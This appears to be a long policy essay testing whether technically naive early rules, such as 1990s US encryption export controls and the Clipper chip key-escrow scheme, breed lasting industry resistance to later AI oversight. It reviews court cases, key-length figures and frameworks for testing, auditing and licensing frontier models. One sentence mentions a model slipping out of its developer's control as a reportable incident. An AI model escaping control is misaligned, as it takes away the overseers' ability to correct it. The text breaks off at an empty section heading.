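# Do Technically Naive Early Regulations Breed Lasting Industry Resistance to AI Oversight?

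## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments often write the first rules for a new technology before their officials know it well. According to one argument in technology policy, the harm from this can outlast the rules, because an industry that has watched officials misunderstand its products stops believing they are competent or honest and then fights later rules it might otherwise have accepted. The usual precedent is the American dispute of the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The argument now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments only recently wrote their first rules and are already revising them.

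Two leaders of the AI company Anthropic have come close to stating it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wrote that regulations commonly backfire, all the more so for fast-changing technologies, and that a taste for extreme measures leads in practice to backlash. Jack Clark, a co-founder, had warned in a 2024 retrospective, which *gpt2 five years on* excerpts, that "policy is a ratchet": governments rarely hand back a power once they have it. But the backlash Amodei describes comes from overreach, and Clark's ratchet would turn just as well under a regulator who understood the technology perfectly. The claim about naive rules is more specific. It needs four things to be true, each leading to the next:

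1. The rule contains a technical error.
2. The error produces distrust, meaning that people in the industry come to believe the regulator is incompetent or acting in bad faith.
3. The distrust outlives the rule.
4. The distrust weakens later safety rules, because legislators drop or dilute them or because firms obey them only in form.

People often treat evidence for one step of the claim as evidence for all of it. For example, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the usual lesson of the encryption dispute, that export controls struggle against software anyone can copy and share at almost no cost. That finding shows whether a rule worked, but leaves open whether its failure made anyone distrustful, since a firm may simply be relieved that a rule does not bind. In the 1980s, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan offered a theory of the step from error to distrust, in which unreasonable regulation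 turns willing firms into resisters. Testing the remaining steps requires evidence from years after the rule has gone.

A chain of four links is also less likely to hold than it may seem. If, for illustration, each link held in 80% of cases given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold in only about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

### What makes a rule technically naive

Foley (2019) points out in *Regulating Contested Reality* that technology regulations rest on an idea of what a technology does or what people use it for. A technically naive rule is one that fails or misfires because its drafters misjudged how the technology works, how it spreads or how firms sell it.

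Suppose a country wants to keep hobby drones away from its airports. Its parliament might pass any of these:

- A naive rule: shops must record the name of everyone who buys a drone. Most hobbyists build their own from general-purpose parts and free software, so the register misses them.
- A strict rule: nobody may fly a drone within ten kilometres of a runway. Delivery companies lose a good part of their business, and the drones stay away from the planes.
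- An outdated rule: pilots must keep their drones in sight. This made sense when the pilot's eyes were the only protection against a collision, and became a nuisance once drones carried sensors that did the job better.
- A rule with an aim the industry does not share: every drone must broadcast its pilot's position. Engineers warn that thieves will be able to find the pilots too. The ministers understand this perfectly well, and want the police to have the information anyway.

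We can tell these apart by judging each rule against its drafters' purpose on the day it took effect. Only the shop register fails that test. The ten-kilometre ban contains no error, though it harms the industry far more than the register does.

An old rule that no longer fits may have been wrong from the start or right for its time. The difference can be hard to see years later, because statutes stay in force. A 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a new statute reshapes business models and creates compliance regimes with their own constituencies, so even a badly designed law persists through inertia. The only way to tell whether a rule was wrong from the start is to compare it with the technology that existed when officials wrote it.

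Separating error from a difference of aims is harder still when the two sides dispute the facts. Foley quotes James Comey, then FBI director, telling senators in 2015 that the bureau's trouble with encryption was "really not a technological problem" but a question of business models. On that view, companies could build products that they could open for the police, but chose not to. Cryptographers answer that criminals can also use any such way in. A law that forced companies to build one would be naive if legislators believed that criminals could be kept out. If legislators knew the risk and accepted it, they would have made a choice that the industry disliked.

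Experts make technical errors too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes such errors in the voluntary safety rules that Anthropic wrote for itself. According to Amodei, when requirements for future models are set out in a fixed list, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. Anthropic could rewrite its list, but legislatures find that much harder, which is part of Amodei's case that AI statutes written in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of imposing "pointless or low-value compliance requirements".

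### Encryption, export controls and AI oversight

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which reveals little or nothing about the original. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines the key as the parameter that determines the transformation in both directions. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) compares the process to locking data in a box that only the same key will open. A thief can force a real box, but an attacker facing well-made encryption has to try one key after another, unless they can steal the key or catch the data before encryption or after decryption. The method is usually public, and only the key is kept secret. The National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that confidence in a method comes from years of open attempts to break it.

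Computers store a key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A key of n bits therefore has 2ⁿ possible values, and every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a computer testing a million keys a second would exhaust in 13 days. The same computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key and about 10²⁵ years for a 128-bit key. A machine a million times faster would search all 56-bit keys in 20 hours but would still need about 10¹⁹ years for a 128-bit key. A legal limit on key length therefore in effect determines who has enough computing power to read the messages, and this changes as computers improve. Some bits in a key may not add to the search. NIST's glossary notes that the key of one older standard has 64 bits, but eight are parity bits, which only help to detect errors, so an attacker has to search at most 56.

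An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. A company whose product is on the government's published list applies for a licence, and officials decide case by case, considering factors such as the destination and the buyer. This system suits physical goods better than software, which crosses a border whenever someone copies a file to a computer in another country.

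AI oversight means the checks that public authorities place on companies that build AI, above all on those that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It takes several forms:

- Testing: outsiders examine a model for dangers. Amodei would make this compulsory for every model above a compute threshold, a legal line that depends on how many calculations went into training the model.
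- Reporting: companies publish their safety procedures or open them to auditors. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks.
- Incident disclosure: companies tell the authorities promptly when something has gone wrong, for instance when a model has slipped out of its developer's control.
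- Licensing: a company may not release a model until an authority agrees.

In practice these overlap. The American government has a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as voluntary in name only. Oversight can also depend on who uses a model rather than on what the model does, much as export controls do. In June 2026 the federal government briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

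### Why distrust and commercial interest are hard to separate

Resistance means that firms lobby against a rule, sue over it, refuse to take part or comply only at the bare minimum. Distrust is one possible cause. The rival explanation is commercial interest. The rule reduces the firm's sales, raises its costs or limits its freedom to act, and the firm would fight it even if regulators had understood the technology well.

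Technical and commercial objections usually appear together because a technical error in a rule nearly always costs firms money. A pointless requirement takes up staff time, and one that weakens a product drives customers away. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* (2016) gives an example. In the 1990s technology companies said that export controls on encryption hurt their sales. Two decades later, when the FBI wanted access to encrypted phones, manufacturers said that compromised encryption would make it harder for them to compete abroad, which is both a technical and a commercial objection. Firms also have a reason to talk about errors rather than money, since legislators are more likely to listen to an engineer who says that a rule cannot work than to a company that says it will earn less. Their public statements are therefore poor evidence of their motives.

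Resistance may also come from a general dislike of regulation that people bring with them into the industry. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed nearly 700 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. Most were Democrats who favoured higher taxes on the rich, but their views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. To test whether this was self-interest, the researchers asked some of them whether Uber's practice of raising fares at busy times was fair, and asked the others the same about florists who raise prices on a holiday. Of those asked, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was, while most Democrats and most Republicans in the general public thought the florists unfair. The founders were also more opposed than Democrats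 to regulating finance, health insurance and oil and gas, by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was only 0.012 larger for drones, self-driving cars and internet data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Computer science students at Stanford already leaned the same way, more so than biology students there.

A grudge against the officials who mishandled encryption would be unlikely to affect someone's views on the price of flowers. The survey measured opinions, not lobbying, and only 16% of those invited replied. Broockman and colleagues also accept that economic interests matter. Still, its results mean that a technology executive may oppose a rule that contains no error and costs the company nothing.

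### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these causes. The table gives the answer that each cause would lead one to expect.

| Question | Distrust after an error | Commercial interest | General dislike of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did opposition begin before the rule? | No, it begins or grows once the error shows | Yes, as soon as firms foresee a cost | Yes |
| Do firms resist all of an agency's rules or only the costly ones? | All of that agency's rules | Only the costly ones | All rules, from any agency |
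| Does resistance fall when officials fix the error but the cost remains? | Yes, though perhaps slowly | No | No |
| Do firms with nothing to lose also object? | Yes | No | Yes |

An error in a regulation cannot have caused opposition that began before the text was written. But timing is easy to misread, because firms often fight a draft or remember an earlier rule from the same agency. Early support is also evidence: according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. A settled dislike of regulation would not easily explain any later resistance from the company, although it is easy to endorse licensing in principle before anyone has written the conditions.

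The best test of whether firms distrust an agency is how they respond to the rules that take the least effort to follow. Firms that distrust it should be reluctant to join even a voluntary information-sharing scheme that would take them an afternoon. If they are just as hostile to agencies that never issued technically naive rules, a general dislike of regulation is the more likely cause.

The nearest thing to an experiment is to fix the error and leave the cost in place, but neither result would clearly support the claim. If resistance falls quickly, the error mattered, but the distrust did not last, which counts against the claim that it outlives the rule. If resistance persists, either lasting distrust or commercial interest could explain it, and we would have to look again at how firms treat the cheap rules. The reverse case, in which a government cuts the cost and keeps the flaw, is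 also useful. Foley describes one from the 1990s, a proposal for key escrow, a system in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can read messages with legal authority. Academic researchers opposed it as inherently insecure, but on Foley's account industry leaders supported it because it promised them easier exports. If that account is right, the companies accepted the flaw for commercial reasons.

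Few firms have no financial stake in regulation, so academics and campaign groups often have to serve as test cases instead. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a paper on export controls for hacking tools, observes that campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, mostly joined industry in opposing government initiatives on both those tools and encryption. Lost sales cannot have been the campaigners' motive, but their opposition still does not show that regulators' technical mistakes caused distrust, because a privacy group would oppose even a technically sound surveillance law.

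Companies that support rules they will have to pay for deserve the same attention. Amodei first held that transparency laws were the right approach while the risks remained unclear, then in 2026 called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models and for a government power to block their release. If companies simply followed their commercial interest, we would expect him to have opposed both measures. But a leading company may gain from requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

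## How encryption export rules misjudged software

For most of the Cold War the American government treated encryption as a weapon, which was reasonable while armies, spies and diplomats were almost its only buyers. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that the policy worked for about forty years. It began to fail when ordinary companies needed encryption for payments and networked computers. Diffie and Landau both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, so their account of the government's motives needs some caution.

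### How the controls worked

The government ran two export control systems. The Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and considered whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The State Department controlled munitions under the much harsher International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Encryption was on the munitions list, along with tanks, body armour and radar. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reproduces the entry, which covered software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

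A company that was unsure whether its product counted as a munition asked the State Department, which took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. If the product was a munition, the company needed a licence that named both the product and the final customer. Diffie and Landau explain that this suited software badly because approval took weeks or months, often longer than buyers would wait, and many companies sold through resellers who did not know the final customers or would not name them. Officials could also refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer could still get an equivalent product in another country.

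In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster export approval for some products. Products that used either of two RSA methods, RC2 and RC4, qualified if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Officials still considered anything stronger case by case. They approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method the government had adopted in 1977, for some uses, such as financial transactions.

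In October 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered the industry a trade, which Jarvis and Martin describe in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Companies could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they promised to build key recovery, a later form of key escrow, into future products. After two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits. Companies had to renew their licences every six months and could lose them if they made no progress on key recovery. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products.

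At the end of 1996 President Clinton also moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption was now legally a dual-use product, but the State Department officials who had handled it moved to Commerce too, and it still got special treatment. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) lists exceptions that Commerce allowed for other software but not for encryption, including one for products already available from foreign sources. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Commerce had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Key length remained central to these decisions until the government liberalised the rules in 2000.

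### How much protection 40 and 56 bits gave

A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, which multiplies the work of a search by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A computer testing a million keys a second needs 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key, compared with 13 days for every 40-bit key. On average it would find the right key halfway through.

Some real machines of the time were far faster. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) reported in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $200 programmable chip could test 30 million keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a personal computer. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 1999, EFF (1999) announced that a worldwide team testing 240 billion keys a second had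 found one in less than 23 hours.

| Equipment | Keys per second | Time to try all 40-bit keys | Time to try all 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1995 | 30,000 | 14 months | 76,000 years |
| One $200 chip, 1995 | 30 million | 10 hours | 76 years |
| $10,000 set-up with 25 chips, 1995 | 750 million | 24 minutes | 3 years |
| EFF machine, 1998 | 88 billion | 12 seconds | 9.5 days |
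| Worldwide team, 1999 | 240 billion | 5 seconds | 3.5 days |

Even people with no special equipment could break 40-bit encryption by splitting the search for the key across many computers. Two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's encryption in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired Blaze and his co-authors, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Their report overstated how easily 56-bit keys could be broken. It estimated that a business spending $300,000 on custom chips could find a key in three hours on average, while EFF's machine, which cost somewhat less, would have needed almost five days on average. But five days of protection was still too little for a company that had to keep secrets for years, and 40-bit keys would have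 been too weak even if the report's estimates for them were far off.

### Where the rules misfired

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code, the human-readable text of a program. The department did not object to the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department ruled that the diskette was a munition. By then readers overseas had bought more than 1,500 copies of the book, according to Jarvis and Martin. Karn appealed twice. The department was supposed to answer an appeal within 30 days, as Karn (1999) notes in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, but it took 119 days to answer the first and 190 to answer the second. The government argued that the printed code took more time and effort to use, which Karn conceded. But only one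 person abroad had to type or scan the code, and everyone else could copy the file.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the list left out one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output from which nobody can work out the original. People use them to check that a file has not changed. Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption method. Roughly, the sender hashes a secret key with the earlier part of the message and combines the result with the next part. A recipient with the same key can repeat the calculation to recover the message. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told Bernstein that he needed a licence for the code and for the academic paper explaining it. It withdrew the claim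 about the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

Free software was a larger problem. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and gave it away. Sharing it inside the United States was legal, but it soon spread around the world. Customs officials opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau observe that the policy assumed a finished product with an identifiable manufacturer. People could get a copy of PGP without applying for one, so officials had no sale to refuse.

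The controls also weakened encryption within the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a second, stronger version for the domestic market was expensive, especially since the two versions had to work together. It would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone. Netscape made a stronger American edition of its browser, but it was so much trouble to get that many Americans used the international one.

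Foreign customers, meanwhile, had other suppliers. In June 1993 the main software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, whose keys were longer than the 40 bits that American companies could easily export. The association represented more than a thousand companies and was lobbying against the controls. Its count also doesn't measure the products' quality or sales, and the survey described only 15 as mass-market programs. Still, it shows that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption without American help.

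Five years later, in 1998, a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advises the government on trade, reported that the controls had a "palpable" commercial impact. Business customers would not buy software without encryption, so American companies had teamed up with foreign suppliers, who added their own encryption to American programs. The subcommittee said the policy had built up cryptographic skills abroad, to the benefit of companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. If so, the controls had encouraged the foreign supply that made them less effective.

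Some of the damage came to light only in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks called FREAK and Logjam. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers had included weak "export-grade" methods so that exported browsers and American websites could communicate, and many websites still accepted them fifteen years after the limits had gone. An attacker who could intercept and alter the connection could trick both sides into using one of these methods and then break it. This put users at risk, including Americans who had never knowingly used an export product. FREAK relied on a bug in several browsers, and Logjam on a flaw in the protocol itself. Both targeted 512-bit keys of the kind that browsers and websites use to agree on a shared secret. Such keys have to be many times longer than the ones in the table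 to be equally strong, and by 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit key with rented computers.

### What the courts decided about code as speech

Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the government could not require a licence to publish his work. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In December she found that the State Department's licensing was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning it forced people to get permission before they spoke. She ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's version in August 1997.

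The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected mainly to the procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines, and allowed no appeal to a court. But the majority also doubted that the government understood source code. Government lawyers had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. The judges replied that it cannot do so until someone has translated it into machine code, and that programmers write it for other people to read. The dissenting judge thought this missed the point, because nearly everyone who wants encryption code wants to use it rather than read it. The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software was expressive, and it left open whether machine code, which only a machine reads, had any protection.

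Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the regulations before the hearing, and the case went back to Judge Patel. In 2003 she ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the case.

Karn did worse. In March 1996, Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code on the diskette was speech, but he upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the software did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Karn argued that the code was already available abroad, but the judge refused to consider this, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. The transfer to the Commerce Department came days before Karn's appeal hearing. The appeal court sent the case back for the lower court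 to consider the new rules, and the case was still going on two years later.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. It also said he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but might need a licence to export it in electronic form. A district court ruled against him, finding that what source code does matters more than what it expresses. The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000) reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. But the court added that national security could outweigh that protection, and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the amended export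 rules.

Of the three cases, only Junger's left a standing appeals court ruling that source code is speech. Even under that ruling, the government could restrict code if it showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. None of the cases ended with a final judgment striking down the export rules.

In all three cases the government changed the rules while the courts were still considering them. Each change may have had good reasons, but plaintiffs who had spent years in court could easily have seen bad faith. Such distrust could arise even if officials understood the technology perfectly.

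### Who was naive

Whether the rules were naive depends on what their drafters were trying to achieve. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. The NSA's specialists certainly knew how little protection a 40-bit key gave. The agency had an interest in foreigners using encryption it could break, so the 40-bit limit reflects a different goal from the industry's rather than an error.

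The limit was even something of a concession. Diffie and Landau point out that an eavesdropper has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's messages would have made that decision much harder.

The gaps that Karn and Bernstein exposed also look less foolish from the NSA's side. Stewart Baker, the agency's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that it was worried about large companies. He said it would have accepted a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP was also very hard to use. On this view, it hardly mattered that a few experts could type in code from a book or build a cipher from a hash function, as long as strong encryption stayed out of the software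 everyone used. But Baker was speaking almost thirty years later. The government also investigated Zimmermann for about three years, which is odd if free software worried nobody, though it is unknown who prompted the investigation.

The distinction between books and disks probably had more to do with the Constitution than with ignorance. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so they knew that people could scan a book. They seem to have exempted books because requiring licenses for them would have been very hard to defend in court.

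The clearest technical error concerned how software spreads. Licensing suited the equipment that companies sold in the 1950s, so the original munitions listing was not naive. The rules of December 1996 are harder to excuse. PGP had been circulating around the world for years when officials wrote a rule that treated posting a program online as an export and made its author responsible for keeping foreigners out. FREAK and Logjam point to a related mistake, since the limits rested on the assumption that weak products would disappear once the government allowed stronger ones. It would be harsh to blame the officials of 1992 for not predicting that weak products would persist, and the programmers who left the old methods switched on for fifteen years share the responsibility.

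The errors about markets were more serious. Officials relied on the dominance of American companies and underestimated how quickly foreign companies would supply what American ones could not export. They also misjudged what customers would accept. By the time the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, EFF had already broken a 56-bit key in public, and buyers around the world wanted 128 bits. Buyers had no reason to accept weak encryption, because strong encryption needed hardly any more computing power.

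Whether the weak encryption sold to Americans was a mistake depends on what officials wanted. Diffie and Landau think the government came to use the export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. If they are right, the single weak version did what officials wanted. But they argue mainly from how the software market worked, which shows that officials benefited from the effect at home but doesn't show that they planned it.

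The oddest technical distinctions mainly affected academics and enthusiasts, and they were the ones who went to court. Companies lost sales, partly because officials misjudged the market and partly because of the 40-bit limit, which the NSA had chosen knowingly. Commercial interest alone would predict about as much opposition as companies showed in these years, so their opposition is weak evidence that technical errors breed distrust.

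The companies may also have thought worse of the officials than they admitted. The Ninth Circuit quotes a 1996 National Research Council study in which software vendors said they had good reason to hide their dissatisfaction, because they were at the mercy of the people who decided on their licences.

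## Key escrow and why it was abandoned

Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption, but no law stopped Americans from using it within the United States. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals. The bureau wanted encryption that a user's enemies could not break but that the police could read in real time, and it wanted to ban all other encryption.

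President Clinton's officials inherited the problem. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had ordered, they saw three options. They could do nothing and gradually lose the ability to wiretap, promote weak encryption and leave businesses and private citizens exposed, or promote strong encryption and keep a spare key. They chose the third, and on 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls.

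### How the Clipper chip worked

The chip used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had developed and classified. Its keys had 80 bits, 24 more than DES keys, so trying them all would take about 17 million times as long. The government let a few outside experts inspect the cipher, including Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who became the chip's best-known defender. They found no shortcut for breaking it in the limited time they had. They estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of searching all Skipjack keys to fall to what a search of DES keys cost in 1993. Each of the 24 extra bits accounts for 18 months of that, a common estimate of how long computing power takes to double.

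The government's access worked as follows:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key. One half of the unit key went to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the other half to the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its unit key, added its serial number, and encrypted the result with a "family key" that was the same in every chip. It then sent this package to the other phone, which would not continue without it.
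3. Police who had a court order for a wiretap recorded the call. A special device containing the family key gave them the serial number.
4. The police sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to NIST and the Treasury, and each released its half of the unit key.
5. By combining the halves, the police could recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Froomkin (1996) points out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that, under this design, police who obtained a phone's unit key could decrypt all its later calls and hear both speakers. He adds that the phone's owner could not get a copy of the key, and that the rules for releasing keys were only internal procedures, which the government could change at any time, perhaps without telling the public. Froomkin, a law professor, criticized the policy, but these points follow from the published rules.

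Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. Congress had never given the government power over private encryption within the United States, and officials did not ask for it. Instead, they planned to buy so many phones that prices would fall and other people would want compatible ones. In February 1994 they made the technology a federal standard, though even federal agencies could ignore it. Clipper was not strictly a rule, but companies had reason to treat it as one because they feared it would become compulsory, and because the government later tied export permission to similar schemes.

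The plan failed commercially. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 secure phones across four models, only some of which had the Clipper chip. Government customers were the main buyers of the Clipper-only model. A related chip for email and files did better because the Defense Department adopted it for a messaging system with a projected two million users.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat Clipper's access feature.

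### The arguments over Clipper

The government had a better case than the chip's reputation suggests. Escrowed encryption was supposed to give users very strong protection against everyone except officials with legal authority, and the National Research Council says that some critics mischaracterised it as weak encryption. Since 1968 the police had been able to tap telephones with a judge's approval, and the chip was meant to preserve that power as calls became encrypted. Denning defended it as a balance between privacy and the wider social good. Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer at the time, argued for it in *Wired*, a technology magazine whose readers were mostly hostile. In 2021 he told Jarvis and Martin that the agency had been right about how criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption.

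Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code to which the government held the keys. But officials hoped that if Clipper met the ordinary demand for secure phones, fewer companies would sell products that the police could not decrypt. This could have worked against careless criminals, even if careful ones bought something else. It is less clear how urgent the problem was, since Denning, who had advised the FBI, later said that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time.

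Only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the proposal were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by opponents of government access to encrypted data. People who write to a standards agency are not typical of the public, but a poll in March 1994 also found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Cryptographers objected that the cipher was secret, so they could not test it. Martin Hellman, a founder of modern cryptography, called the proposal unworkable and said the government had put it together much too quickly. Companies complained that the chips were expensive, came from a single supplier and might not work with other products.

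Historians disagree about when the companies turned against Clipper. In Foley's account, industry leaders at first supported it and agreed to make or sell compatible products, while academics opposed it. Kehl and colleagues report that 26 large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association within about two months of the announcement. AT&T was one of them, although it had agreed to put the chip in its phones, so a company could evidently sell Clipper products and still dislike the policy. Foley's account may be right about the few companies with a Clipper product to sell, but it does not describe the whole industry. The early months of Clipper are therefore poor evidence that companies will accept a technical flaw in exchange for easier exports, and the events of 1996 are better evidence.

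### The National Research Council's advice

The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, 13 of whom had security clearances. Those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without seeing any classified material. This mattered because officials had often defended the policy by referring to secrets they could not discuss. The committee's main recommendations included these:

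- No law should prohibit any form of encryption within the United States.
- Congress and the administration should make policy through open public discussion.
- Policy on commercial encryption should follow the market more closely.
- The government should relax export controls gradually but keep some of them. Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily. They should also be able to sell stronger products to approved customers who agreed to provide decrypted data in response to a lawful request.
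- The government should help the police and intelligence agencies adapt to encryption. It should explore key escrow, but only as one part of a wider strategy.

The committee also identified a mistake about what customers wanted. A company that encrypts its files needs a spare key in case it loses the original. The police most wanted to hear telephone calls, but hardly anyone needs a spare key to a call, because the callers can hang up and try again if the key fails. The committee therefore thought it unlikely that many people would voluntarily choose escrow for their communications.

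The experts misjudged the technology too. They expected 56-bit DES to be good enough for most purposes for another ten years, but EFF broke a DES key two years later.

The committee also warned that government secrecy often leads to "public distrust and resistance". It expected companies to make some concessions to the police and the intelligence agencies, but not if these were far out of line with what the market needed, so it attributed most of the companies' resistance to commercial interest. It criticised how slowly officials made decisions in a fast-moving industry, but did not suggest that technical errors had made companies doubt the government's competence.

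### From escrow to key recovery

By then the government had changed the scheme, proposing "software key escrow" in 1995. Companies could choose their own cipher, and private firms would hold the keys. In return, companies could export products with keys of up to 64 bits. Froomkin lists the conditions. A company could not publish its source code, so outsiders could not check the product properly. The software had to stop working if anyone altered it and block communication with products that had no escrow. Each firm holding keys had to employ someone with a security clearance. These conditions would have made the product hard to sell even to customers who did not mind escrow.

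In July 1996 the government announced another version, which it called key recovery. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that officials now marketed the idea as something customers would want because they were bound to lose their keys.

| | Clipper, 1993 | Software key escrow, 1995 | Key recovery, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Skipjack, which was secret | The company's choice | No secret cipher; DES qualified for export |
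| Who would hold the keys | Two government agencies | Private firms approved by the government | Trusted private parties |
| What companies stood to gain | Government orders and perhaps easier exports | Exports of up to 64 bits, once escrow was in place | Exports of 56 bits at once, in return for a promise to develop key recovery |

The prospect of immediate exports, the last entry in the table, persuaded some companies to cooperate. When Gore made the offer in October 1996, 11 companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and RSA, formed the Key Recovery Alliance to develop encryption they could export worldwide. Membership later grew to more than 50, and Gore's office spoke of a "critical mass" of companies willing to cooperate.

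It is odd that these companies signed up if they deeply distrusted the government. Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard had all criticised Clipper in 1993. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, had spent a day with Bill Gates of Microsoft planning how to bring down the encryption rules. Yet the companies were now tying their product plans to six-month export licences that officials could refuse to renew. Either they believed that officials would keep their side of the bargain, or they thought the exports were worth the risk.

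A third possibility is that the companies did not mean their promise to develop key recovery. The promise required little of them at first, and the exports began immediately. In September 1997, while RSA was in the alliance, Bidzos wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had genuinely wanted to help, while others just hadn't wanted to say no. Jarvis and Martin conclude that nobody knows whether the companies intended to deliver. Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, an undated web history, puts the membership at only 30 and says that the alliance disbanded in 1999 under pressure from civil rights groups.

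If the companies were insincere, their cooperation was a form of resistance, since they were doing the minimum needed to get their licences. But distrust need not have been the reason, because even a company that fully trusted the government would have been tempted to take the exports and put off the expensive part.

### The security argument against key recovery

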